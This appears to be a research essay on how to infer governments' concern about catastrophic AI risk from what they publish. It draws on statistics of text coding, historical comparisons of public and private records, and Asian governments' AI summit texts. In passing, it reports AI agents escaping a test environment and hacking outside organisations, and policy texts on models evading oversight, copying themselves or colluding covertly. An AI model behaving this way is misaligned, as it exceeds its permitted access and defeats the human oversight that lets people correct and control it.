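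Zhumadilov's study of frames in 86 countries' AI strategies measures emphasis instead of coverage. Zhumadilov uses language models, with human validation, to identify the frames in all available strategies published between 2017 and 2026, in several languages. Each frame in a strategy gets a salience score, and together the scores show how the document's emphasis is distributed. Preliminary results suggest that frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among lower-income and middle-power states.

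A salience score depends on how much else the document covers. If a 100-page strategy spends ten pages on catastrophic risk, and the next edition keeps all of that text but adds 100 pages about skills and data centres, the share falls from 10 to 5 percent. Zhumadilov also relates the scores to countries' income, region, political system and AI capacity. These characteristics could affect how openly a government speaks as well as what it believes, so a correlation with them would not show which of the two caused the difference in scores.

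Emotional language is another possible sign of worry. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and spent six months observing three committees that were drafting AI strategies. They found that the strategies attach values to AI, connect it to national identity and everyday life, and set fear against hope to create a sense of urgency. The interviews and observations indicate that drafters chose this language deliberately, for the wider public as well as policymakers.

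Much of the fear in these strategies could be about something other than catastrophe, such as falling behind other countries. A model that scored documents for fear might therefore rate a government anxious about its competitors above one that calmly described how people could lose control of AI. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what readers feel. The drafters' feelings are just as hard to determine, since they chose emotional language for its effect.

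In the study of African governments described earlier, Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full. They had considered computational methods but decided that the speeches and statements in their study were too few and too varied in genre, length and language. They coded the strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail. They say Morocco has gone furthest in Africa in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. But they rate both its strategy and Nigeria's "High" for safety, so the ratings don't show this difference.

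Iluobe and Selvan also warn that their data don't directly measure implementation or the capacity to govern AI. Strategies often contain ambitions that a government can't yet carry out. This matters for inferring concern, because a ministry can promise safeguards without being worried about the risks or having the money or staff to put the safeguards into practice.

### When about half the mentions are false

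Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents, or 5 percent, mention catastrophic risk. On average, a coder with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent will correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag 47.5 of the 950 that don't mention it. The coder therefore flags 92.5 documents, which gives an apparent rate of 9.25 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

The same coder would do well on a common subject. If 400 of the documents mentioned discrimination, the coder would flag 390, of which 360 would actually mention it. A test of accuracy on common risks therefore gives little evidence of how reliable a count of rare ones is.

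If the researcher knows both error rates, a formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 percent. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A researcher who mistakenly thought this rate was 3 percent would estimate that 7.2 percent of the documents mention catastrophe, and one who thought it was 8 percent would estimate 1.5 percent.

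The map's figure for AI pursuing its own goals could have this problem. If the model catches 90 percent of true mentions and wrongly flags 3 percent of documents, about 20 of the 38 mentions would be false. The actual error rates may be higher or lower.

Estimating the error rates takes a lot of reading. A random sample of 200 documents would contain only about ten real mentions. If the coder found nine of those ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55 percent to nearly 100. People can work more efficiently by reading all 93 flagged documents to remove the false positives, and then a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many mentions the coder missed.

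Halterman and Keith recommend another correction, which doesn't require separate error rates. People code a random sample, and the researcher calculates how far the model's rate in that sample exceeds theirs. Subtracting this difference from the model's rate for all documents gives the corrected estimate. Suppose people find mentions in 10 of 200 sampled documents, or 5 percent, and the model flags 19, or 9.5 percent. The difference is 4.5 percentage points. If the model flags 9.25 percent of all documents, the corrected estimate is 4.75 percent.

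The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. By Halterman and Keith's formula, the margin of error in this example is about plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The 200 human codes alone would have given an estimate of 5 percent with a margin of about 3.0 points, so adding the model's codes for 1,000 documents made the estimate less precise. If the model's false-positive rate were 1 percent instead of 5, the margin would fall to about 2.2 points and the model would be worth using.

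This kind of correction cannot fix a bad definition. If a codebook counts bank runs as catastrophes, the people who check the model will count them too, and the corrected figure will include them. Halterman and Keith found in simulations that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction removed the bias caused by an incomplete codebook.

### Unequal errors in two languages

Coding errors are especially troublesome when their rates differ between the countries being compared. Suppose that 20 percent of documents in each of two languages mention catastrophic risk, and that the coder wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest in both. Suppose also that it correctly flags 90 percent of the documents that do mention it in the first language but only 60 percent in the second, perhaps because it misses more of the second language's phrases for loss of control.

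| | First language | Second language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Real mentions found | 18% | 12% |
| False positives | 4% | 4% |
| Flagged rate | 22% | 16% |

Two equally outspoken groups of governments now appear to differ by six percentage points. With 500 documents in each language, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.015). Collecting more documents would lower the p-value without removing the false difference.

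Correcting each language with its own error rates restores 20 percent in both. Using an average sensitivity of 75 percent for both languages instead gives 24.3 and 15.7 percent, which widens the gap from 6 to 8.6 points. So a researcher needs a human-coded sample in every language, even if kappa is good for the whole collection. Saeri and colleagues designed their search for English, so they asked a fluent reader to search their seven Chinese documents by hand.

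Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) examines a common method of guessing Americans' race from their surnames and where they live. The method disproportionately classifies minority residents of wealthier, more educated areas as White, which makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. Similarly, a coder that often missed mentions of catastrophic AI risk in the language of the more outspoken government could make two very different governments look alike.

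### Perfect coding and unknown beliefs

Even if every coder agreed on every passage, the codes would describe only what officials wrote. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about companies, calling disclosure an "imperfect proxy" for recognising a risk. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors, or mention it without doing anything about it. Of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. This is good evidence of what those companies are willing to publish, but it doesn't show that their managers worry more about discrimination than about misalignment.

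The illustrative omission rates given earlier (70 percent for concerned governments, 95 percent for unconcerned ones) suggest that better coding would be of little help to a reader who starts with a 50 percent estimate of concern.

| Result for one strategy | Estimate with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives | Estimate with perfect coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention | 43% | 42% |
| Mention | 77% | 86% |

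Better coding is useful when a document seems to mention catastrophe, because it removes doubt about whether the mention is real. When a document doesn't seem to mention catastrophe, even perfect coding lowers the estimated probability that the government is concerned by only one more percentage point, and it remains uncertain how often worried governments stay silent.

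## Historical checks of public words against private records

The earlier calculations relied on guesses about how often worried governments stay silent. Captured archives, secret recordings and declassified files can replace some of those guesses, because they preserve what leaders said in private while making public statements. Such records are rare, and researchers have mostly used them to study whether a leader's general outlook was the same in public and in private, and less often whether a government kept quiet about a particular danger.

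### What German propaganda gave away

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) followed German broadcasts and newspapers and tried to work out what Nazi leaders were planning. George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, checked some of the unit's inferences against German records, including Hitler's orders and the diary of his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels.

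The analysts first looked for a fixed sign, such as a theme that always appeared before an attack. They didn't find one, because the Nazis prepared their audiences differently for each action. They then turned to what George calls the indirect method. The analyst works out what the leaders want a message to achieve with a particular audience, and asks which plans would give them a reason to want that at that moment. If the leaders would have said something else under a given plan, the analyst treats that plan as unlikely.

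In April 1943, for example, news came out that Japan had executed captured American airmen. German media covered the executions prominently and hinted that Allied airmen shot down over Germany might suffer the same fate. An FCC analyst concluded that Germany was not planning to copy Japan. The analyst reasoned that Germany would need a long campaign to justify such a drastic and legally doubtful step morally, and no such campaign had appeared. On 10 May, Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler had no intention of following the Japanese procedure.

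Counting the threats would have led to the opposite conclusion. Most content analysts at the time counted frequencies, and Franzosi's *Content Analysis* quotes a 1959 remark that this had been their main activity in the 1930s and 1940s. George argued that the presence or absence of a theme can tell an analyst more than its frequency. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of his 1959 book, called the dispute between the two approaches less important than the question of how to combine them.

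Absence was also central to a harder problem in 1943. After the German defeat at Stalingrad, Nazi propaganda promised another offensive against the Soviet Union, but in early March the promises stopped. An FCC analyst saw that this could mean either that Germany had no offensive planned or that it was keeping quiet for another reason, perhaps to hide an attack or to leave room for a separate peace. The analyst did not choose between these explanations until June, and George reconstructs the reasoning:

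- German propaganda normally boasted that Germany held the initiative, and with morale falling at home the propagandists needed such boasts more than ever.
- A vague promise of an offensive would not have helped the Soviet Union, since Germany could only hope to hide the time and place.
- The propagandists had begun to praise defence, which was unpopular and lowered morale further. They had no reason to do this if an offensive was coming.

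The analyst concluded that a major offensive was unlikely. George judges this correct because Hitler, in his order of 13 March, wrote only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and the offensive that began at Kursk on 5 July was smaller than those of the previous two summers. That judgment is generous, since Kursk became one of the largest battles of the war. But the analyst did better than the officials in Washington who, according to a note in George, in late May still expected an attack on a "monstrous" scale.

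A British analyst made similar use of gaps in German propaganda about a secret weapon, the V-1 flying bomb. From June 1943, German propagandists promised retaliation for Allied bombing. The analyst believed them because they had not previously misled the German public about increases in Germany's strength. Goebbels also avoided making such promises more than about three months before he expected to keep them. The promises stopped for several days in August and again in September, and were vaguer about timing when they resumed. Both gaps came shortly after Allied raids on sites connected with the weapon, so the analyst inferred that the raids had delayed it. On 10 September, Goebbels recorded that Hitler said the raids had set preparations back four to eight weeks. Germany first used the V-1 in June 1944.

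These successes do not give a general accuracy rate for reading governments. George chose the cases in his article because he could verify them against historical records, and the evidence for one of the four, about German threats to Brazil, was still indirect. His 1959 book has 20 case studies, including some failures, but he scored only the inferences he could check. In one failure, from 1942, American analysts looked for signs that Germany expected an Allied landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. According to the CIA review, nobody had told them to look for German worries about North Africa, where the Allies landed that November.

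The method also requires more background knowledge than most readers of AI documents have. Analysts could interpret the silence about an eastern offensive because they knew how German propagandists usually behaved, and because those propagandists had a strong reason to keep boasting. They could also see when the silence began. When a ministry has never mentioned AI catastrophe, there is no such change to examine. The omission would be much more informative if a minister had warned about loss of control in every speech for two years and then suddenly stopped.

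Central control also made the German case easier. Goebbels knew many of Hitler's plans and personally supervised important promises, so a change in the propaganda often reflected a change in the plans. By contrast, the officials who draft a national AI strategy may not know what the prime minister thinks about extinction. George also limits the method to deliberate actions for which leaders prepare an audience, so it wouldn't apply to a private belief that leaders don't intend to act on.

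### Saddam Hussein and Kennedy on tape

Saddam Hussein recorded thousands of his private meetings and telephone calls, partly to keep track of what his ministers had promised. American forces found the recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. In 2014, two political scientists used them to test the common objection that politicians say one thing in public and another in private. They compared 58,000 words of his private talk about international affairs with 330,000 words from public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

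Software scored both sets of words on four traits, and the researchers compared the results with average scores for 110 world leaders.

| Trait | What the software measured | Private | Public | Average leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View of others | Balance of friendly over hostile verbs for other people's actions | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| View of himself | The same balance for his own and Iraq's actions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
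| Belief that he controls events | Share of verbs that describe action by himself or Iraq | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Complexity of thought | Balance of words like "possibility" over words like "definitely" | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Saddam saw a hostile world and favoured hostile responses both in public and in private. The main difference was that he thought in more complex terms in private. The researchers also scored his remarks about the United States, Iran and Israel separately, which gave 16 comparisons between public and private speech. In 13 of them, both scores fell on the same side of the average leader's score. The researchers concluded that a leader's public speech can reveal private beliefs.

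However, two scores on the same side of the average can still be far apart. When Saddam discussed Iraq's own actions towards the United States, he scored 0.37 in public and −0.14 in private (lower scores mean more hostility). Both scores are below the average of 0.54, so they count as a match, but the gap between them is more than three times the standard deviation among leaders. The private score is based on only about 7,000 words. If it is accurate, his public speeches greatly understated how confrontational he was prepared to be.

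In private, he was speaking to ministers and generals who depended on him, and he may have performed for them as he did for crowds. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that diaries or similarly personal material might reveal a third version of his views. The same doubt applies to what officials privately tell foreign partners about AI.

President John F. Kennedy also taped his meetings. Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist who compared Kennedy's public and private statements in 2009, likewise found evidence that public speech can reveal private beliefs. But a leader with a consistent outlook can still hide something important, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In public, his administration rejected a Soviet proposal to trade the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey. In private, Kennedy told his advisers that most people would consider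 the trade fair, and his brother Robert assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed if Moscow kept the assurance secret. American officials denied for years that there had been a deal.

A comparison of verbs would probably miss this, because it scores how a leader talks about the subjects that come up. If the leader sounds equally hostile and confident in public and in private, keeping a secret may not change the scores. A prime minister could sound cautious and cooperative about technology everywhere but mention extinction only in cabinet. The findings about Saddam and Kennedy therefore support inferring general attitudes from public speech much better than they support inferring a lack of concern from silence.

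### Public and private threats over Berlin

Between 1958 and 1963, the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used over 18,000 documents from the crisis to test which Soviet signals influenced the White House. Katagiri and Min expected private threats to be more credible than public ones, partly because public statements have to address several audiences at once. An influential theory of crisis diplomacy predicts the opposite, because a leader who backs down in public suffers politically.

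They used 10,715 records of public statements, 3,977 American diplomatic cables reporting private conversations, and 3,726 internal White House documents. They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words, coded a sample by hand for signs that the Soviet side was willing to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to code the rest. They also searched newspaper reports for hostile actions and found 91, of which 81 were delays or detentions of military convoys.

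Public statements varied more than private ones in how much willingness to use force they expressed. Among statements by senior officials, the variance was 0.029 in public and 0.019 in private. When Katagiri and Min included everyone's statements, the variances were closer, at 0.038 in public and 0.033 in private. Private statements also tended to be more threatening.

Some of this difference may come from how Americans collected the material. A monitoring service translated Soviet broadcasts and press releases in bulk, while diplomats reported the conversations they considered worth sending to Washington. Their selection would have removed some noise from the private record before researchers saw it. A similar problem could arise with private evidence about AI, because someone who meets a minister is more likely to write down a striking remark about extinction than an hour of discussion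 about data centres.

Katagiri and Min then estimated how much one more signal changed the number of White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet intentions. These are their results for senior officials' statements, after adjusting for elections, other disputes and the change of president:

| One additional signal | Immediate change | Long-run change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile action | +4.5% | +11.6% |
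| Private threat | +2.1% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | +1.1% | +2.8% |

The effect of public threats was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Actions had about twice the effect of private threats, although neither was large.

These figures measure how the White House reacted to signals, not whether the signals were sincere. Katagiri and Min cite a historian who found that the first Soviet ultimatum, in November 1958, was largely improvised, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, still hoped for a peaceful settlement. In a private conversation in August 1961, Khrushchev said that his country would fight if the West forced its way into Berlin, but he also called it "ridiculous for two hundred million people to die over two million Berliners." A reader could take this as a threat or as an admission that he did not want to carry one out. The White House may have been right if it gave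 more weight to his private words, but the study can't establish that.

The study suggests a problem with averaging a government's public statements about AI. If ministers address investors, voters and foreign partners in different terms, the average may describe a position that nobody in the government holds. Separating the statements by audience first would be more informative. The study also somewhat supports the idea that a government's conduct may be better evidence of its concern about AI than its words.

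### An oil company's public doubt

Companies can provide clearer examples of public understatement, because lawsuits and journalists sometimes expose their internal documents. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, 2017) compares what the oil company and its predecessors wrote about climate change for different readers between 1977 and 2014. Supran and Oreskes coded 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and advertorials (paid advertisements written like newspaper opinion pieces).

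They found that 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt. A researcher who had read only the advertorials would have badly misjudged what the company's scientists believed.

ExxonMobil rejected the study as inaccurate and accused Supran and Oreskes of activism. The company later argued that they had combined statements by Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged in 1999. The objection is reasonable, because one company's advertisements can't show that another company contradicted its own memos. Supran and Oreskes replied in 2020 with a larger set of advertisements and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

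Even if the percentages are right, they can't be used to estimate how often worried governments omit catastrophic AI risk. Most of the advertorials discussed climate change and cast doubt on it, whereas an AI strategy that never mentions extinction takes no position on it. An oil company also has an unusually strong reason to play down climate change. A ministry that wants investment in data centres has a similar reason to play down the dangers of AI, but it also has to answer to parliament and the public.

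Scientists wrote many of the internal documents, while the company's managers and public-relations staff were responsible for the advertorials, so the documents may not show what the people behind the advertorials believed. Some managers may have sincerely doubted what their scientists told them. An AI safety institute and an economics ministry could disagree in the same way.

### Britain and the hydrogen bomb

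A British case from the 1950s is closer to the problem of AI documents because it involves a government choosing what to tell the public about a possible catastrophe. In 1955, a secret committee under the civil servant William Strath examined what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. It estimated that ten of them could kill 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, together almost a third of the population. The government kept the Strath report secret until 2002.

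Civil-defence advice for the public was much milder. In 1963, the government published *Advising the Householder on Protection against Nuclear Attack*, which told people how to prepare a refuge room, store food and whitewash their windows against heat. It presented nuclear war as something a careful household could prepare for. Anyone judging the government's concern from the booklet alone would have thought the government much calmer than the Strath committee's estimates justified.

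But the government sometimes expressed its fear publicly, so the public record contained both alarming and reassuring documents. In March 1955, Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in a situation "both measureless and laden with doom". In its 1957 defence white paper, the government admitted that Britain could not adequately protect its people from a nuclear attack.

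The differences between these documents fit their purposes. Churchill was justifying a British hydrogen bomb, and the 1957 white paper was defending a policy of relying on nuclear deterrence, so the government had a reason to emphasise the danger in both cases. The booklet was meant to help people survive and perhaps to keep them calm. The government withheld the detailed casualty estimates from all these readers, but it disclosed the general danger when doing so supported its policy.

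This gives some reason to check parliamentary debates and defence documents before treating a silent AI strategy as evidence of low concern. However, British governments may have been more open about the bomb than governments today would be about AI. By 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs and newspapers had reported on their effects, so a government that never mentioned the danger would have seemed absurd. The danger of an AI catastrophe is more disputed, so a worried government can avoid the subject without its silence seeming strange.

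### Estimating how often worried governments stay silent

Of these examples, the British case best matches the AI problem, but one case can't provide an omission rate. The other cases can't be combined to produce one either, because Saddam's 13 matches out of 16 and ExxonMobil's 12 percent measure different things, and the Berlin percentages describe an audience's reactions.

The available cases are also a biased sample. Private records tend to become public after a war, a scandal or a lawsuit, and people are more likely to write about them if they contradict what the public heard. Governments that were open about their private worries attract less attention. Relying on famous cases would therefore make concealment look more common than it is. Destroyed records and worries that nobody wrote down could have the opposite effect.

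A better study would start from the private records. Researchers could select declassified assessments of severe dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and dam failures, without first looking at what the government had published. For each one, they would check whether senior decision-makers shared the assessors' worry. They would then look for a public plan or strategy on the same subject from the same period, and record whether it mentioned the possibility of mass death.

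The study would also need cases in which decision-makers had considered a danger and privately dismissed it. Without them, it could estimate how often worried governments stay silent but not how often unworried ones do, and the likelihood ratio requires both rates. Almost none of the historical comparisons provide the second rate, because researchers usually start with leaders who turned out to have strong private views.

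Even a careful study would leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose researchers found 20 suitable cases in which a government was privately worried about a danger, and the public document omitted the danger in 14 of them. The estimated omission rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. If unworried governments omit the danger 95 percent of the time, one published strategy that omits it would lower the estimated probability that a government is concerned from 50 percent to between 32 and 48 percent.

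That range accounts only for the uncertainty from the small sample. A researcher would still have to decide whether omission rates for pandemics and nuclear war apply to AI. Results from the same country would be more persuasive than a worldwide average, since Japan's documents on earthquakes may be better evidence of Japanese drafting habits than Britain's documents on nuclear weapons.

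## What India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea say to different audiences

Records of today's private cabinet discussions about AI will probably stay closed for decades. Until they open, researchers can compare what a government tells different audiences in public. The same ministers address investors, parliaments, safety researchers and foreign leaders, sometimes within a few days.

### Fixing the date or the audience

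A researcher can see how a government adjusts its words to its readers by comparing texts from about the same date that address different audiences. If a ministry warns safety researchers about loss of control and leaves the warning out of an investment brochure two days later, its ministers probably haven't changed their minds, so the difference is in framing. To see whether the government's position has changed, the researcher can compare texts of the same kind, for the same audience, from different dates.

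Suppose a researcher has coded texts that one ministry wrote for two audiences before and after a serious AI accident. These invented figures give the share of texts that mention loss of control.

| Audience | Before the accident | After the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers | 60% | 80% |
| Investors | 5% | 25% |

After the accident, mentions rise by 20 percentage points for both audiences, so the framing gap stays at 55 points. The rise in texts for investors is more informative, because the ministry has more reason to keep quiet there. If the share of investor texts with mentions had stayed at 5 percent, the ministry might only have been telling safety researchers what they wanted to hear. Even a rise for both audiences could mean either that the accident worried ministers or that it made an existing worry easier to voice.

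For AI, the obvious dividing line is July 2026. That month, OpenAI said its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

The table below sorts texts from the four governments into three codes: explicit catastrophe, loss of control, and responsible-AI language only. The Japanese chief cabinet secretary's briefing fits none of them, because in his reported remarks he names no severe risk and uses no responsible-AI language.

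| Government | Domestic strategy or law | Press release or briefing | Safety-institute text | Summit declaration | Leader's statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025: loss of control | December 2025: responsible-AI language only. February 2026: loss of control | Institute's early research themes, such as bias and deepfakes: responsible-AI language only | Bletchley, November 2023: explicit catastrophe | Narendra Modi in Paris, February 2025: responsible-AI language, plus reassurance about superhuman machines |
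| Singapore | AI strategy update, May 2026: responsible-AI language only | Launch of the framework for AI agents, January 2026: responsible-AI language only | Singapore Consensus, May 2025: loss of control | Bletchley: explicit catastrophe | Lawrence Wong, September 2026: loss of control |
| Japan | AI law, 2025: responsible-AI language only | Chief cabinet secretary, November 2026: no severe risk named | Guide to evaluating AI safety, September 2024: responsible-AI language only, judging by its headings | Bletchley: explicit catastrophe | Sanae Takaichi, November 2026: loss of control |
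| South Korea | AI law, in force since January 2026: responsible-AI language only | Launch of the safety institute, November 2024: loss of control | The institute's mission, from the same announcement: loss of control | Bletchley: explicit catastrophe | Lee Jae-myung at the UN, September 2025: loss of control, as a metaphor |

Each government has at least one text of its own that mentions loss of control, so all four discuss more than responsible AI. But none of their own texts in the table plainly describes mass death or the collapse of society. Only the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries negotiated, explicitly mentions catastrophe.

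Pairs of texts that are close in date or similar in type give a better comparison of audiences than a full row does, because texts in the same row can be almost three years apart. South Korea's press release and institute mission come from the same announcement, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### How the summit texts name severe risk

The Bletchley Declaration contains both kinds of language. Computer Weekly reports that its signatories saw "substantial risks" in deliberate misuse and in unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. They also said governments needed to address fairness, transparency, privacy and bias.

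The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main government texts. In the leaders' text, *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, governments supported new safety institutes and recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop the most advanced systems. They also named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. A ministerial statement the next day described severe risks much more concretely, including models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. India joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration, so its apparent position at Seoul depends on which text a researcher uses.

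| Text | How it names severe risk | India | Singapore | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm, problems of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety of the most advanced AI, in general terms | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Weapons, evasion of human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
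| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | General references to safe and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | General references to secure and trusted AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security", human control | Not at launch | Yes | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Loss of control, weapons, large-scale damage | Not listed | Not listed | Sources conflict | Not listed |

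A change of hosts explains the shift in what all four governments signed between 2023 and early 2025 more simply than a drop in their concern does. Britain convened the Bletchley meeting to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, whereas France and India built their summits around adoption, access and public benefit. The four governments largely signed what the hosts proposed.

The September call is more informative because most governments didn't sign it. The leaders of Norway and Finland initiated it, and the Finnish president's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Leaders or foreign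 ministers from 20 countries signed at launch, as did the president of the European Commission. Singapore was the only one of these countries from East, South or Southeast Asia. The Straits Times calls it the only Asian country to sign, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

Even this text is milder than the warnings that preceded it. The Straits Times reports that on 8 September the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Two weeks later, the leaders wrote that scientists and executives were warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". They did not mention death or extinction. They may have left these out so that 20 countries could agree on the text, or many of them may not have shared Coxon's fear.

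Suppose 20 percent of concerned governments and 5 percent of unconcerned ones would have signed by launch day. A signature would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the estimated probability that a government is concerned from 50 to 80 percent. A missing signature would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and lower the estimate only to 46 percent. These rates are guesses, but under any plausible rates, signing a selective text would be stronger evidence of concern than signing the New Delhi declaration, which more than 80 countries endorsed.

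A missing signature can be weak evidence about a government's concern. France, Britain, Japan and India were not among the signatories of the September call, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, which names loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France and Britain as signatories, but not Singapore, which had signed the September call. These differences probably don't mean that France and Britain became worried in those seven weeks while Singapore stopped worrying.

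The September call also remained open to other leaders, so a dataset should record when each government signed and describe India, Japan and South Korea as absent at launch rather than as refusing to sign.

### Singapore: two days in May and a signature in September

Singapore offers the clearest comparison between audiences. Josephine Teo mentioned loss of control to safety researchers two days before her government published its May 2026 strategy update, which didn't mention it. She probably didn't change her mind in that time, so the difference is almost certainly in framing, but it doesn't show how worried she was.

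The Singapore Consensus, which came out of the April 2025 meeting of safety researchers, discusses the subject at greater length. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use, and it treats loss of control as a risk that researchers should learn to assess. Scientists wrote most of it, although some Singaporean officials contributed. It is good evidence that the government was willing to host and promote this work, but weaker evidence that ministers shared every concern in it.

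The government's guidance for companies is more practical. Its January 2026 framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, advises firms to limit what an agent can do and to have people approve important steps. The examples of harm are on the scale of an unauthorised payment or a leak of customer data. A coder could reasonably classify the advice under loss of control, since it is about people's ability to stop a system, but it doesn't show whether Singapore fears a catastrophe.

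The texts Singapore signed with other governments also became stronger between February and September 2026. In New Delhi it endorsed a declaration about trusted and widely available AI, and in September Lawrence Wong signed the call for human control. The two texts had similar audiences, and the July incidents happened between them. However, India drafted and steered the first text, while Norway and Finland initiated the second, so the stronger wording shows what Norway and Finland wanted to say. Singapore's own decision was to join the minority of governments that signed the second text.

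Wong explained that decision on Facebook the next day. The Straits Times quotes him as writing that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" and that the risks cross borders. His main readers were presumably Singaporeans, which counts against the idea that ministers discuss control only with foreign experts. But he had just signed an international statement and needed to explain it. In the published quotations, he refers to AI becoming more powerful but does not mention the July incidents or describe what would happen if people lost control.

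Singapore's government had taken an interest in the subject before those incidents. Teo had raised it two months earlier, and the government had hosted researchers on it the year before. In September, though, the prime minister himself asked for mandatory tests and perhaps a new international institution. His worry may have grown after July, or he may already have been worried and found it easier to say so afterwards. He may also have joined mainly because friendly governments had started a respectable initiative that fitted Singapore's foreign policy.

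Singapore's foreign minister has also called for a UN convention on AI. A government's own proposal is usually better evidence of concern than its signature on somebody else's text, because the wording isn't borrowed. But Singapore has long promoted treaties, which protect small states from larger ones. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the final negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the UN's convention on mediation is named after Singapore. A Singaporean foreign minister might therefore propose a convention on any technology that crossed borders, whether or not he thought it could cause a catastrophe.

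The evidence suggests that Singapore's leaders regard human control of advanced AI as a real policy problem and leave it out of at least some domestic documents. We do not know how likely they think mass death or extinction is. The next edition of the national strategy would be a useful test because it would address roughly the same readers as the May 2026 update. A passage on loss of control would suggest that something had changed since May. If the strategy omitted the subject while ministers kept raising it abroad, the choice of audience would better explain the omission.

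### India: a risk that disappears from summaries

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, India's main domestic text, mention loss of control several times. They were written by a committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up in July 2025, and the government released them that November. One of their six categories of risk is "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety". The committee also warns that advanced systems might create covert ways of communicating, work together and cause "disruptive loss of control".

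In a separate passage on remedies, the committee says AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, and proposes that people be able to review or override AI outputs at critical decision points. Where systems act too fast for this, as in high-speed trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. In its final recommendations, the committee asks the government to "Require human oversight and other safeguards to mitigate loss of control risks", especially in critical infrastructure.

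These passages discuss loss of control in the sense of people failing to stop a system, but the harm they describe is disorder, market disruption or damage to infrastructure. None mentions mass death. The committee also concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". That is a more direct sign of limited concern than silence would be, although a government could fear the most advanced foreign models and still think an Indian law would do little about them.

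On 19 December 2025, a junior minister described the Guidelines to the upper house of parliament. According to the Press Information Bureau's release, his examples of risk included bias and lack of transparency but not loss of control. The contrast with November could look like a decision to keep an alarming subject from parliament.

The Guidelines themselves make that less likely. Near the beginning, the committee summarises India's approach in ten points. The summary lists five of the six categories that appear later: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It omits the sixth, loss of control, as does the preface by the government's principal scientific adviser. The subject was therefore already missing from summaries in the same document, before anyone had a new audience to consider.

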